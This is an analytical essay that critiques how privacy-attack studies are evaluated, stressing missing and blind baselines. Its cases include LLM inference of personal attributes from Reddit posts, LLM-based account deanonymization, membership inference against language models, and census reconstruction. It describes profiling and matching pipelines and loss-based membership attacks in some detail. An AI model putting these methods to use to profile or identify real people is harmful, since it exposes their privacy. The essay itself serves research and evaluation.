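Two of the researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and writing down what they could infer. They wrote only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible labels (520 profiles with eight attributes each), presumably because most profiles gave no clues about most attributes. The profiles also came from 381 forums that the researchers had picked as likely to reveal personal details. GPT-4's 85% score therefore covers only details that a careful reader had already found, and does not mean that someone could learn 85% of the eight attributes for a typical Reddit user.

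Human readers wrote the answer key, so their mistakes can distort the model's score. The model is marked correct when it repeats a reader's mistake, such as assuming that a woman who mentions "my wife" is a man. If it notices something the reader missed, it is marked wrong or, where the reader wrote no label, gets no credit. The test therefore cannot show that a model infers more than people can.

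The researchers then dropped the 118 labels they were least certain of, which left 1,066. This was reasonable, since doubtful labels are a poor standard for marking answers, but it removed mostly hard cases. It removed 4% of the labels in the two easiest of the five difficulty levels and 26% of those in the three hardest. The two easiest levels' share of the labels rose from 74% to 78%.

The paper calls GPT-4's accuracy near-human, but the people it compares GPT-4 with wrote the answer key, so their answers are counted as correct by definition. The closest available measure of human accuracy is a check in which the second reader agreed with the first on 90% of labels. That is about 5 points above GPT-4's score, but the check covers only labels both readers felt fairly sure about, while GPT-4 had to answer everything. GPT-4 was correct on 92.7% of the 222 labels on which the two readers agreed.

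The readers had forum names and a search engine to help them, but GPT-4 had neither. For 51 labels, the forum name was the only clue the readers found, yet GPT-4 inferred many of these labels from the text alone. GPT-4's disadvantage strengthens the result, whereas unequal information usually favors the model over the baseline.

The marking is a smaller concern. When a free-text answer such as a city did not match the label exactly, GPT-4 decided whether the two meant the same thing, and a person checked only the answers that still had no match. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted some of its own answers, this check would not have caught them.

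### The baselines it has and the ones it lacks

The study includes two comparisons with simpler methods, both in appendices and on data other than its main dataset. One uses PAN 2018, a competition in which programs had to tell from 100 tweets whether the writer was male or female. GPT-4 classified 90% of 1,900 writers correctly. The best competition entry, trained on 3,000 labelled writers, classified 82% correctly. Half the writers were women, so giving the same answer every time would be right for 50%.

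The two scores were measured on different writers because the researchers did not have the official test set and drew their sample from the training set instead. The 8-point gap is too large to be due to chance in sampling, although some of the tweets may have been in GPT-4's training data. The gap is the study's best evidence that a language model extracts more from text than older methods do.

The other comparison used census records instead of text. GPT-4 and XGBoost predicted five facts about foreign-born New Yorkers from other facts in their records, such as their sex from their age, job and working hours. XGBoost was trained on about 100,000 records, while GPT-4 was given no examples. GPT-4 clearly beat the constant guess and nearly matched XGBoost on birthplace, income and sex. It has evidently learned a good deal about which traits go together, so it can also score well on a profile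 with very few clues.

The main result has no such comparison. The simplest baseline to add would be a constant guess, which always gives the most common answer for each attribute. Its overall score is the number of labels that match those answers, divided by all 1,066 labels. The paper reports how many labels each attribute has but not how many of the 279 people were men, so readers can work out only the minimum scores in the table. If 200 were men, always answering "male" would get 72%, and GPT-4's lead on sex would be 26 points instead of 48. A constant guess would rarely be right about location, since the labels range from Houston to Singapore.

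A keyword script would probably do well on sex and relationship status, which together make up 42% of the labels. The phrase "my wife" is nearly enough to identify both. Readers placed 89% of the relationship labels and 75% of the sex labels in the two easiest levels. Running a script first and scoring GPT-4 only on the labels the script missed would separate inferring a detail from reading it in the text, as in the invented example of the parents.

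The third missing baseline uses the list of forums where each person posts. Many of the 381 forums are named after cities, states or countries, so a rule could guess the place whose forum someone uses most. This answer key would give the rule an unfair advantage, because the readers also relied on forum names. But anyone browsing Reddit can see those names, so a stalker could realistically use the rule instead of a model. A model that was no better at finding someone's city would add little, except where people avoid local forums.

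### Masking what people state outright

One experiment partly substitutes for the keyword script. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymization tool, which replaced names, places, organizations, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. With so many possible places, always guessing the same one would score far below 55%, so GPT-4 must have been using something other than the masked words, such as dialect or local habits.

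The tool covered five of the attributes. The published percentages and label counts imply that GPT-4 got 410 of those 507 labels right before masking and 274 afterwards, so about a third of its correct answers depended on words that the tool removed. Accuracy fell most on the easiest labels, from 85% to 44%. At the third level of difficulty, it fell only from 78% to 64%. It also fell slightly at the hardest level, from 69% to 62%, but that level has only 13 labels, and the difference is a single answer.

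Some of what remained may still have been stated outright, because an anonymization tool can miss a misspelt town or a nickname for a city. This one also seems to have replaced each letter with an asterisk, which reveals the length of the hidden name. Searching the masked comments for a list of place names and their nicknames would show how much the tool missed. The test also left out sex and relationship status, for which a few obvious phrases probably matter most.

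### Newer models and other answer keys

GPT-4 is long out of date, but the Reddit profiles are not public, so outsiders cannot test newer models on them. Results on other data are not dramatically higher. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a system that splits the work of profiling someone among several agents. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that system's accuracy as 85% to 92%. Models could still be improving without scoring much higher. If two careful readers agree on only 90% of labels, and one reader's labels are the answer key, a better model has little room to improve its score.

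Asking people about themselves, as Zaman and Garimella did, makes for a more informative test. With openly stated answers removed, Llama scored 0.76 for gender, compared with GPT-4's 97.8% on Reddit. The models, texts and measures all differ, so the gap isn't a direct estimate of how much the older design inflates scores, but it suggests that results from profiles with visible clues will not carry over to people in general.

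Another option is to label people using what they have written about themselves, rather than guesses about them. *SPARC* (2026) describes RedDust, a dataset that labels more than 300,000 Reddit users by searching for statements that disclose their age, gender, job, hobby or family status. An evaluator who uses such labels has to remove the disclosing statements from the test. Even then, people who disclose their age in one comment may be more likely to hint at it in others.

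The prompt also affects what a score means. The 2023 prompt calls for a guess about every attribute, so when the text contains no clues, the model will tend to give a common answer and sometimes be right. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) allows the answer "Unknown", forbids guessing from stereotypes and requires the clues behind each answer. A model may still rely on a stereotype and find a clue to justify its answer. But allowing "Unknown" lets an evaluator report how often the model answers and how often those answers are right, instead of combining the two in a single accuracy figure.

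Guessing from stereotypes is hardest to rule out when the text is only a name. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, had Europeans enter their own names and check what GPT-4o associated with them. The model was right about sex or gender for 94.4% of participants and about sexual orientation for 82.9%. But if about 93% of the participants were straight, always answering "heterosexual" would beat the model on sexual orientation by about 10 points. The researchers say that it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether an answer comes from memorized facts, inference or base rates.

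In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) address the concern that GPT-4o might simply guess common traits by noting that it was also accurate about less common ones, such as blue eyes. However, their method supplies the first two letters of the true answer, along with 20 random pairs of letters. Few random pairs begin the name of an eye colour, so "bl" could be a strong hint. Repeating the test with only random pairs would show how much of the accuracy comes from the name.

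### When a model writes the test

*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthPAI, a set of artificial profiles made because real ones are hard to share. It is now a common test set. GPT-4 invented 300 people and gave each a likely writing style. Language-model agents then played these people on a simulated Reddit and wrote 7,823 comments. The researchers instructed the agents to reflect their profiles strongly without stating the contents. GPT-4 tagged each comment with the attributes it revealed, a person corrected the tags, and the researchers kept the tags that matched the profile.

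Testing a language model on text written by another model playing a person is circular, because the clues come from associations the two models may share. Suppose both associate retired teachers with gardening and careful punctuation. The model playing a retired teacher will write neatly about roses, and the model being tested will correctly infer a retired teacher, even if real retired teachers write nothing like this. A good score therefore shows that one model can identify the persona another was given, but not whether it can infer the traits of real people from their writing.

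Discarding the tags that did not match the profile creates a second problem. Before this step, the human reader's conclusions matched the profiles 83% of the time. In the other cases, the comments led a careful reader to the wrong answer. Real posts also contain misleading clues, and someone profiling strangers cannot filter them out.

Staab and colleagues' original paper has a more extreme case of the same problem. GPT-4 played both a chatbot trying to extract a user's location, age and sex and the user trying to hide them. The chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations, but these involved only 20 invented users.

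Yukhymenko and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their synthetic data are realistic. People shown single comments correctly identified them as real or synthetic only 51.9% of the time. The 18 models tested ranked in much the same order as on the real profiles. GPT-4's accuracy for each attribute was within 12.5 points of its accuracy on real data, though its overall score was lower, at 76%.

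The first finding shows that the comments sound human, but not that a 50-year-old nurse would write them. The stable ranking is also weak evidence, since a more capable model should be better at interpreting both people's writing and other models' writing. The lower score does show that the circularity has not made the test trivially easy. But the researchers attribute the drop mainly to real people stating facts about themselves more openly, and that difference could hide any advantage the models gain from shared assumptions. A more direct check would be to train a simple word-count classifier on the synthetic comments and test it on writing by real people who have answered a survey about their traits. If it did no better than a constant guess, the links between words and traits in SynthPAI would probably be invented.

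Half of the 300 SynthPAI profiles have a medium income, so always answering "medium" would be right for about 50%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4. For age, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that always guessing the median is within five years for 24.0% of the people. GPT-4 got 69.4%. GPT-4's lead over a constant guess is about 17 points for income and 45 for age, even though its accuracy is similar for both. These comparisons are approximate, because the constant guesses cover all 300 people and GPT-4's scores cover only those with a confirmed label.

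The same 2026 study is unusual because it compares every result with a constant guess. It tests whether someone could learn about a writer from a language model's internal memory of the text, without seeing the text. A method trained on other authors got within five years of the right age 47.7% of the time, almost twice the rate for the constant guess. That is a real gain on this dataset, but GPT-4 designed each writing style to suit the writer's profile, which may make age easier to detect than in real people's writing.

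Scores on SynthPAI from different sources may not be comparable. Yukhymenko and colleagues count 1,110 labels for 300 people, while *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* counts 700. AIMS's *SynthPAI*, a record kept at Stanford of the 18 models' answers, lists 294 people and allows half marks. A new model's score should be compared with an older one only if both models answered the same questions and were marked the same way.

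### Whether people can see it coming

If people knew what their posts revealed, they could leave it out. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 240 Americans could recognize what 32 short texts from SynthPAI revealed. According to the dataset, each text revealed one of eight attributes. Each participant saw four texts and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each attribute. On average, participants recognized the revealed attribute 48% of the time. Choosing ratings at random would give 40%, because two of the five ratings counted as "likely".

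A participant who answered "likely" for everything would have scored 100% for recognizing the revealed attribute, so the researchers also calculated a score that gives equal weight to recognizing that attribute and ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58 on this score, which the researchers compared with 0.40 for random ratings. Random ratings are a weak baseline because answering "likely" every time, or "unlikely" every time, scores 0.50. Random ratings score lower only because the middle rating always counts as wrong. The participants' lead is 0.18 over random ratings but 0.08 over either constant answer.

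They did have some insight. The two scores together imply that they correctly ruled out about 68% of the attributes that the texts did not reveal, so their false positive rate was at most 32%. They therefore scored at least 0.16 on Peirce's measure, which is recall minus the false positive rate and is zero for any constant or random answer.

The answer key probably understated how well participants recognized what a model could infer. They did worst when the listed answer was occupation, choosing it only 21% of the time and most often choosing age instead. One of these texts begins "Turning 30 was chill for me" and later mentions driving people around. The dataset's answer is that the writer is a taxi driver. Participants who said a model could infer the writer's age were surely right, but they were marked wrong.

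Wang and colleagues tested whether participants could foresee an inference, but did not ask them to guess the writer's job or city, so the result isn't a human baseline for the models' accuracy. It is relevant to whether people can protect themselves, as is the second half of the experiment, in which participants knew which attribute a text revealed and tried to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites prevented the inference, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's.

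### Matching accounts to people

Knowing someone's age and city often helps identify them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can identify people by matching two profiles that belong to the same person. The method can leave a profile unmatched when confidence is low, so precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct. The table gives recall, here the share of people matched correctly, at 90% precision.

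| Task | Candidates | Language models | Older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | About 55% | 0.1% |
| Match posts in one film forum to posts in others | 9,781 | 8.5% | Near 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier posts to their later ones | 10,000 | 67.3% | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 68% comes from the LinkedIn task with only 1,000 candidates. The answer key is much better than one based on people's guesses. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. For the Reddit tasks, they split one person's posts into two profiles. The researchers acknowledge that these people may be easier to match than people who try to stay anonymous.

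The language-model method first summarizes each profile. It then converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar. A stronger model picks the best match from this shortlist, and a final step estimates how likely the match is to be right.

The older method adapts a well-known 2008 attack, which identified people in anonymous Netflix data by comparing their film ratings with public ones. For the LinkedIn task, it reduces each person to a list drawn from 332 attributes, such as programming languages, employers and cities. The similarity of two people is

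(total weight of the attributes they share) / (total weight of the attributes that either has)

where an attribute that *c* users have gets a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so that sharing a rare one counts for more. The film version compares titles, ratings and dates. For the earlier and later Reddit posts, the method looks only at which forums each person used and adds up the weights of those they share.

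This method is respectable for tidy data but a weak baseline for text. In the last task, it uses only a list of forums, while the language models also get at least 100 comments from each period. It also doesn't adjust for how many forums someone uses, so people who post in many forums look similar to everyone. Dividing by the total, as the LinkedIn version does, would be an easy improvement.

The film task comes closest to an equal comparison. The researchers say that both methods used the same titles, ratings and dates, but their illustration of the matching step shows the language model also comparing remarks about actors and scenes. A language model estimated the ratings, since few people give a film a number in a forum comment. The older method therefore relied partly on a language model, and it may have performed worse with these estimates because it was built for exact ratings.

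Recall at 90% precision also penalizes a method for unreliable confidence scores. In the LinkedIn task, the older method ranked the correct account first for 5.1% of people, far more often than a random choice among 89,000 would, so the attributes do contain information about identity. Recall fell to 0.1% because the method's confidence scores did not separate its good matches from its bad ones. Reporting how often each method ranks the right person first, alongside recall at 90% precision, would show how much of the gap between methods comes from better matching and how much from better confidence scores.

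The obvious missing baseline is a search that compares the TF-IDF weights of two profiles. It might easily find someone who mentions the same small town, dog breed and video game in both periods. Writing style could provide another baseline. The linear classifier in *CHiPS* identified authors perfectly from short character sequences, though it had far fewer authors to choose from. Lermen and colleagues leave combining style and content to future work, and *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that uses measurements of style.

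The paper's own results suggest that a simpler search might have some success. Comparing the numerical summaries, without the later reasoning steps, achieved 38.3% on the earlier and later Reddit posts and 26.3% on the LinkedIn task. Language models produced those summaries, so this isn't a simple baseline, but it shows that much of the task consists of finding similar text. Until someone tests the word-based search, the evidence supports saying that language models far outperform this adaptation of the Netflix attack, but not that they outperform every simpler method.

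In a separate experiment, an agent with web access tried to name 338 Hacker News users from summaries of their posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and cost $1 to $4 per person. The paper says this could take a human investigator hours, but no investigator attempted the task, so the agent's accuracy and speed can't be compared with those of a person using a search engine.

Base rates matter here as well. In the table, everyone has a true match among the candidates, which an attacker could rarely assume. If a share π of the people have a match, then

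precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

where *R* is recall, *W* is the share of people with a match whom the method assigns to the wrong account, and *F* is the share of people without a match for whom it proposes one anyway. Suppose *R* is 50%, *W* is 3% and *F* is 2%. Precision is 94% when everyone has a match, 70% when one person in ten does and 20% when one in a hundred does.

Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their method could still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require *F* to be no more than about one in a million. Their test included about 5,000 people without a match, which is too few to establish such a low rate. Even if the method made no false matches among them, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of its proposed matches would be correct.

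## Tests that withhold the supposed source of information

When Lermen and colleagues matched pairs of profiles, nobody doubted that the information came from the text. Other claims are about the source itself: that a language model reveals which texts its developers trained it on, that published statistics expose people's census answers, or that a brain recording contains the sentence someone was reading. Correct guesses alone are poor evidence for such claims, because the guesser may have got them right another way.

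A *blind baseline* is a guesser that gets all the same information except the supposed source. Suppose someone with access to a hospital's diagnostic model can tell which patients have diabetes with 80% accuracy. If a guesser who has never used the model but knows the patients' ages and weights gets 78%, only the 2-point difference is evidence of a leak. The same test works for part of an image, such as when the face in a dating photograph is covered.

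### Was this text in the training data?

An author might use membership inference to try to show that a company trained a model on a book without permission, and an evaluator might use it to check whether a model has already seen the test questions.

Most attacks rely on the fact that training makes a model less surprised by the texts it has seen. The attacker runs a text through the model and calculates its *loss*:

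loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p* over all *n* tokens

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But a model also finds clichés and simple sentences easy to predict when it has never seen them, so many attacks adjust for difficulty. One, named Zlib after a compression program, takes into account how far the text can be compressed. Another, Min-K%, looks only at the tokens the model found least likely.

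To test an attack, an evaluator needs texts that were in the training data (*members*) and texts that were not (*non-members*). If the two groups are otherwise alike, a guesser without access to the model can do no better than an AUC of 50%. But many companies keep their training data secret, so researchers have often had to assemble the groups afterwards, from texts they thought were or were not in the training data.

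In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight published test sets for these attacks. For each one, they built a guesser that had no access to the model, and it outscored the best published attack.

WikiMIA is the clearest case. Its members, the texts presumed to be in the training data, are excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are from pages about events after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates could have seen only the members. The best attack found 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. Random guessing with the same false-positive rate would have found 5% of the members.

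Das and colleagues wrote a script that extracts the dates from each excerpt and labels it a member if the latest date is before 2023. The script found 52.3% of the members at the same false positive rate. They then trained a classifier on word counts from 80% of the excerpts, and it found 94.7% of the members in the remaining 20%. An excerpt's vocabulary evidently reveals its period even when it contains no telling date.

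| Test set | Measure | Best attack | Blind guesser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Book excerpts (BookMIA) | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Other Wikipedia excerpts | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Excerpts from scientific papers | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| Whole papers, all earlier months against one later month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
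| Whole papers, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Old books (Project Gutenberg) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Narrowing the gap in time did not remove the problem. Papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used by a conference with a March deadline. Members and non-members also differed in other ways. The non-member image captions were machine translations into English, so they lacked the stray Russian letters and special spaces that appear in a few member captions. The books in the Gutenberg set had carefully matched publication dates, but the website had since changed the header it adds to each book, including a link that used to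 end in ".htm" and now ends in ".html".

The word-count classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, while many attacks use no labels. The aim here is to find out whether someone can pass the test without the model, so the blind guesser should have every advantage except access to the model. The labels would be an unfair advantage if the aim were to compare methods of detecting membership.

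Das and colleagues' conclusion that these evaluations reveal nothing about whether models leak their training data is slightly too strong for BookMIA, where the attack may have detected some real leakage. Excerpts from one book could fall on both sides of the classifier's split, so a character's name might identify a book whose status the classifier had already learned. When the researchers kept each author's books on one side, the classifier's AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3%, below the attack's 88.0%. The test set is still badly flawed, but its members came from books that GPT-3 was known to have memorized, which makes some real leakage more plausible.

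As with COMPAS and the workers' majority vote, methods that nearly tie in the table may use different information. Adding the attack's output to the word-count classifier would show whether the model provides any information that the word counts don't.

### Better tests of membership

If a coin toss decides which texts go into the training data, no property of a text can predict whether it was included. Every blind guesser then has an expected AUC of 50%, including those nobody has thought to try. This is a much stronger guarantee than matching the included and excluded texts on dates or vocabulary.

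Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found similar flaws in six test sets, including some that members of the team had built, and set out four remedies. Evaluators can use models whose developers released a random split between training and test data. They can put unique random sequences into the training data, or fine-tune a model on a random part of a smaller dataset. Finally, they can correct statistically for differences between groups already collected, though this remedy requires the most trust in the correction.

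Removing duplicates after a random split can make the two halves differ again. Suppose a rare document exists in two copies. If both land in the training half and the developers remove duplicates there, one copy remains. If both land in the test half and the developers remove only texts that also appear in the training half, both remain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this effect in *CheckMIABench* and cite a word-count classifier that reached an AUC of up to 86% on parts of a set cleaned this way. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids the problem.

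Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using models whose developers had published the order of the training texts. The order is random, so the texts before any point in training resemble those after it. They took a copy of a model saved partway through training and used the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 49.0% and 50.5%. Six published attacks on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 48.7% and 51.3%, none significantly above chance. The margin of error was about 2.5 points, so the tests could have missed a small leak, but these scores are far below the best attack's 83.9% on WikiMIA.

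Those attacks may have been too weak. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with about a billion parameters, on random subsets of a collection of web pages. For each text, their attack compares the target model's loss with the losses of models that trained on the text and models that did not. With ordinary training, which passes through the data once, the AUC ranged from 54.7% to 69.9% across models. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 62.0% to 74.4%. Because the training texts were chosen at random, these scores are evidence that the models leak information about which texts they trained on. Few attackers could use the method, though, because it involved training 128 comparison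 models.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also covered later stages of training. It matched texts that the OLMo 2 models had not seen with training texts that had similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates. A blind word-count classifier averaged exactly 50% and stayed within 2 points of that for every type of text. The 15 attacks that need no labels had an average AUC of 58%. The best was Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, at 68%.

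The overall figure combines very different results for different types of text. Among the more effective attacks, the average AUC was 62% for general web pages but 88% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the largest model, the five best attacks averaged 97% on those problems. A word-count classifier can miss other differences between the groups, so it would also be useful to run the same attacks on a model that was never trained on the problems. A score near 50% would confirm that training on the problems caused the high scores.

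When Shi and colleagues skipped the matching and picked members at random from a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the simple loss attack rose by 29 points, while that of Zlib fell by 31. A flawed test set can therefore lead researchers to miss a real leak or to report one that doesn't exist.

Practice is still uneven. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) includes results on WikiMIA and an updated version of it because few other test sets work for OpenAI's closed models, and it acknowledges the difference in dates. On a test set like WikiMIA, acknowledging the difference is not enough, because the reader can't tell how much of the score comes from the dates. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) includes a word-count classifier among its comparisons.

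### What an attacker could infer without the model

In an attribute inference attack on a trained model, the attacker knows most of someone's record and uses the model to work out the rest. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares such attacks with *imputation*, the routine statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the known ones. An attacker who imputes learns from other people's records and never uses the model, so imputation is a blind baseline.

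One of their models was trained on the records of 50,000 Texas hospital patients to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone. The attacker tried to find out which patients were Hispanic. Existing attacks are *black-box*, meaning they see only the model's output. They try each possible value in the record and choose one based on how well the output then fits the known procedure. In three of four tests of accuracy, on hospital and census records, three of these attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

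Jayaraman and Evans then set a task closer to what an attacker might want. Given 10,000 patients, 28% of them Hispanic, the attacker had to list the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. They also introduced a *white-box* attack, which looks inside the model for the ten artificial neurons whose activity best indicates that a patient is Hispanic. The table shows the share of the 100 listed patients who were Hispanic, depending on how many other patients' records the attacker had.

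| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack alone | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack alone | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| White-box attack with imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The black-box attack alone was no better than choosing patients at random. Imputation alone scored 62%, and combining it with the black-box attack scored 60%. Without the imputation baseline, that 60% could be mistaken for a serious leak. The white-box attack gave no clear benefit to an attacker with 5,000 records but considerably helped one with 50. How much a model leaks therefore depends on what the attacker already knows, and a blind baseline needs the same knowledge as the attacker.

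The advantage with few records is probably smaller than it looks, because the baseline was weak there. With 50 records, imputation did worse than random selection. In a similar test on census records, imputation scored 55% with 50 records but 25% with 500, even though more data should have helped. The researchers used a neural network for imputation, which may not suit such small samples. A regression on two or three facts might have done better.

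Average scores also obscure the risk to some people. Even with 5,000 records, the white-box attack confidently flagged about 76 patients as Hispanic whom imputation rated as unlikely to be. About 39 of them were Hispanic.

The model had mostly revealed patterns in the population rather than facts about the patients in its training data. Removing the most vulnerable patients' records and retraining the model gave those patients little protection. Testing whether a model helps an attacker therefore requires a different baseline from testing whether people are harmed by having their records in the training data. The baseline for the first test is an attacker without the model, and the baseline for the second is an attacker who has the model but targets people whose records were not in its training data.

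Giomi and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, built a test for the second question. Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones, so that an organization can share them instead. Before running the program, the evaluator randomly sets aside some real records as a control group. The evaluator then attacks both the people whose records the program used and the controls, and calculates

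risk = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the attack's success rate on the people whose records the program used and *c* is its success rate on the controls. If the attack is right about 70% of the first group and 60% of the second, the risk is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. The 60% reflects general patterns that would expose people whether or not they took part. The method also compares the attack with uninformed guessing, because an attack that cannot beat a guess is too weak to show that the data are safe.

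### The dispute over the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau publishes statistics for areas as small as a single block. To find out whether these could expose individual answers, its researchers treated 6.2 billion numbers from nine tables of the 2010 census as a system of equations. The solution was a list of hypothetical people, each with a block, age, sex, race and ethnicity. When the researchers compared the list with the confidential records, 46.48% of the entries matched a real person on all five items. The Bureau used this experiment to justify adopting *differential privacy* for the 2020 census. This method adds random noise to published figures so that they barely depend on any one person's answers.

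Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had no baseline for how many matches would occur by chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes, drawing residents' ages and sexes from the national distribution. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone in a block 52.6% of the time. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two gives 40.9%, only about 6 points below the Bureau's figure.

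This guesser still used the 2010 census itself to find each block's most common race and ethnicity. A stricter version could have taken these from the previous census.

The main objection to Ruggles and Van Riper's test is to how they counted matches. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of them Bureau researchers writing in their own name, explain that the Bureau matched records one to one, so if the list contains two identical people and the block has only one such person, only one entry counts. Ruggles and Van Riper counted a guess as correct if anyone in the block fitted it, so ten guesses could all match the same woman. Under that rule, someone who guesses "50-year-old female" every time is right 57% of the time, although such women were less than 1% of the population.

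The objection is sound, but the example exaggerates its effect, since Ruggles and Van Riper's guesser varied its answers. In their simulation, a random combination of age and sex had a 75.8% chance of appearing in a block of about 250 people. If all combinations are equally common, that implies about 176 of them, and 250 random guesses matched one to one would be right about 55% of the time. One-to-one matching therefore lowers the rate substantially, but chance still produces many matches. Jarmin and colleagues also say Ruggles and Van Riper found that random guessing beat the Bureau's 46%. That was true only for age and sex. With race and ethnicity included, their figure was 40.9%.

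Supporters of the critics have also compared figures that measure different things. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) compares 41% for chance with 45% for the Bureau. The 41% requires a match on race and ethnicity, but the 45%, as Ruggles and Van Riper describe it, is the rate at which the Bureau's list matched commercial data on block, age and sex alone.

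Chance explains much less in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau's list was right about just over 20% of them, compared with 2.6% for random guesses of age and sex. Ruggles and Van Riper reply that the key table gives ages in five-year groups, so a year picked at random from the right group will be correct about a fifth of the time. This explains why the score was not higher, but it assumes that the tables reveal each person's sex, race and five-year age group almost perfectly, which is far more than someone guessing without the tables would know.

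In another experiment, the Bureau corrupted the source by swapping half of all households with households in other blocks before making the tables. The match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The Bureau concluded that swapping does not protect people, but Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that most of the matches had been due to chance, and suggested that swapping every household would give nearly the same result. That test would have been a blind baseline and would have settled the disagreement, but the Bureau did not run it.

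The two sides also disagree about how many people an attacker could identify by name. The Bureau linked its list to commercial records and confirmed the identity of about 17% of the population. As a baseline, Ruggles and Van Riper proposed picking people at random from the commercial records and checking how many of them the census also recorded on the same block. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) gives the Bureau's worst case, in which the attacker already has accurate names and addresses. The attacker would then make 238 million identifications, and about 180 million of them, or 76%, would be right. This attacker already knows each person's age and sex and is trying to learn their race and ethnicity. Guessing the most common answer in the block is right 77.8% of the time, so the 76% average again provides no evidence of a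 leak.

The best evidence for the Census Bureau's side comes from *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), which looked at 3.4 million people who were unique in their block and differed from its most common race and ethnicity. Always guessing the most common race and ethnicity would be wrong for all of them, but the reconstruction was right for 95%. Using surnames as well would get some right, but hardly that many.

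Using only published data, an attacker could tell that the blocks where these people lived were correctly reconstructed. That weakens Ruggles's argument that a private investigator would give up on realizing that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. Chance therefore accounts for most of the original headline figure, but the tables did expose a minority of people, especially those who differed from their neighbours.

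### Replacing the signal with noise

Some systems cannot run without an input, so instead of removing the source, an evaluator can replace it with noise. Jo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* with systems said to turn brain activity into text. The brain recordings came from electrodes on the scalps of people reading sentences, and the systems used a language model to produce the words.

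Many earlier evaluations used *teacher forcing*, which gives the system the correct preceding words each time it predicts a new one, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. Given "The film won three Academy", a language model will predict "Awards" without any brain data. Jo and colleagues stopped providing the correct words and also replaced the brain recordings with random numbers in training, in testing or in both. The systems could score about as well on noise as on real recordings, so the earlier scores were not evidence that the systems had read anything from the brain.

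As with masked photographs, the better blind baseline is a system both trained and tested on the altered input. Its score measures how much a system can gain just by learning what sentences in the dataset tend to look like.

Noise can also be too easy to beat, because longer sentences take longer to read, so a real recording may reveal a sentence's length even if it contains nothing about the words. Each sentence could instead be paired with a real recording of the same length, made while the person was reading a different sentence. This would keep such clues and remove only the connection with the meaning.

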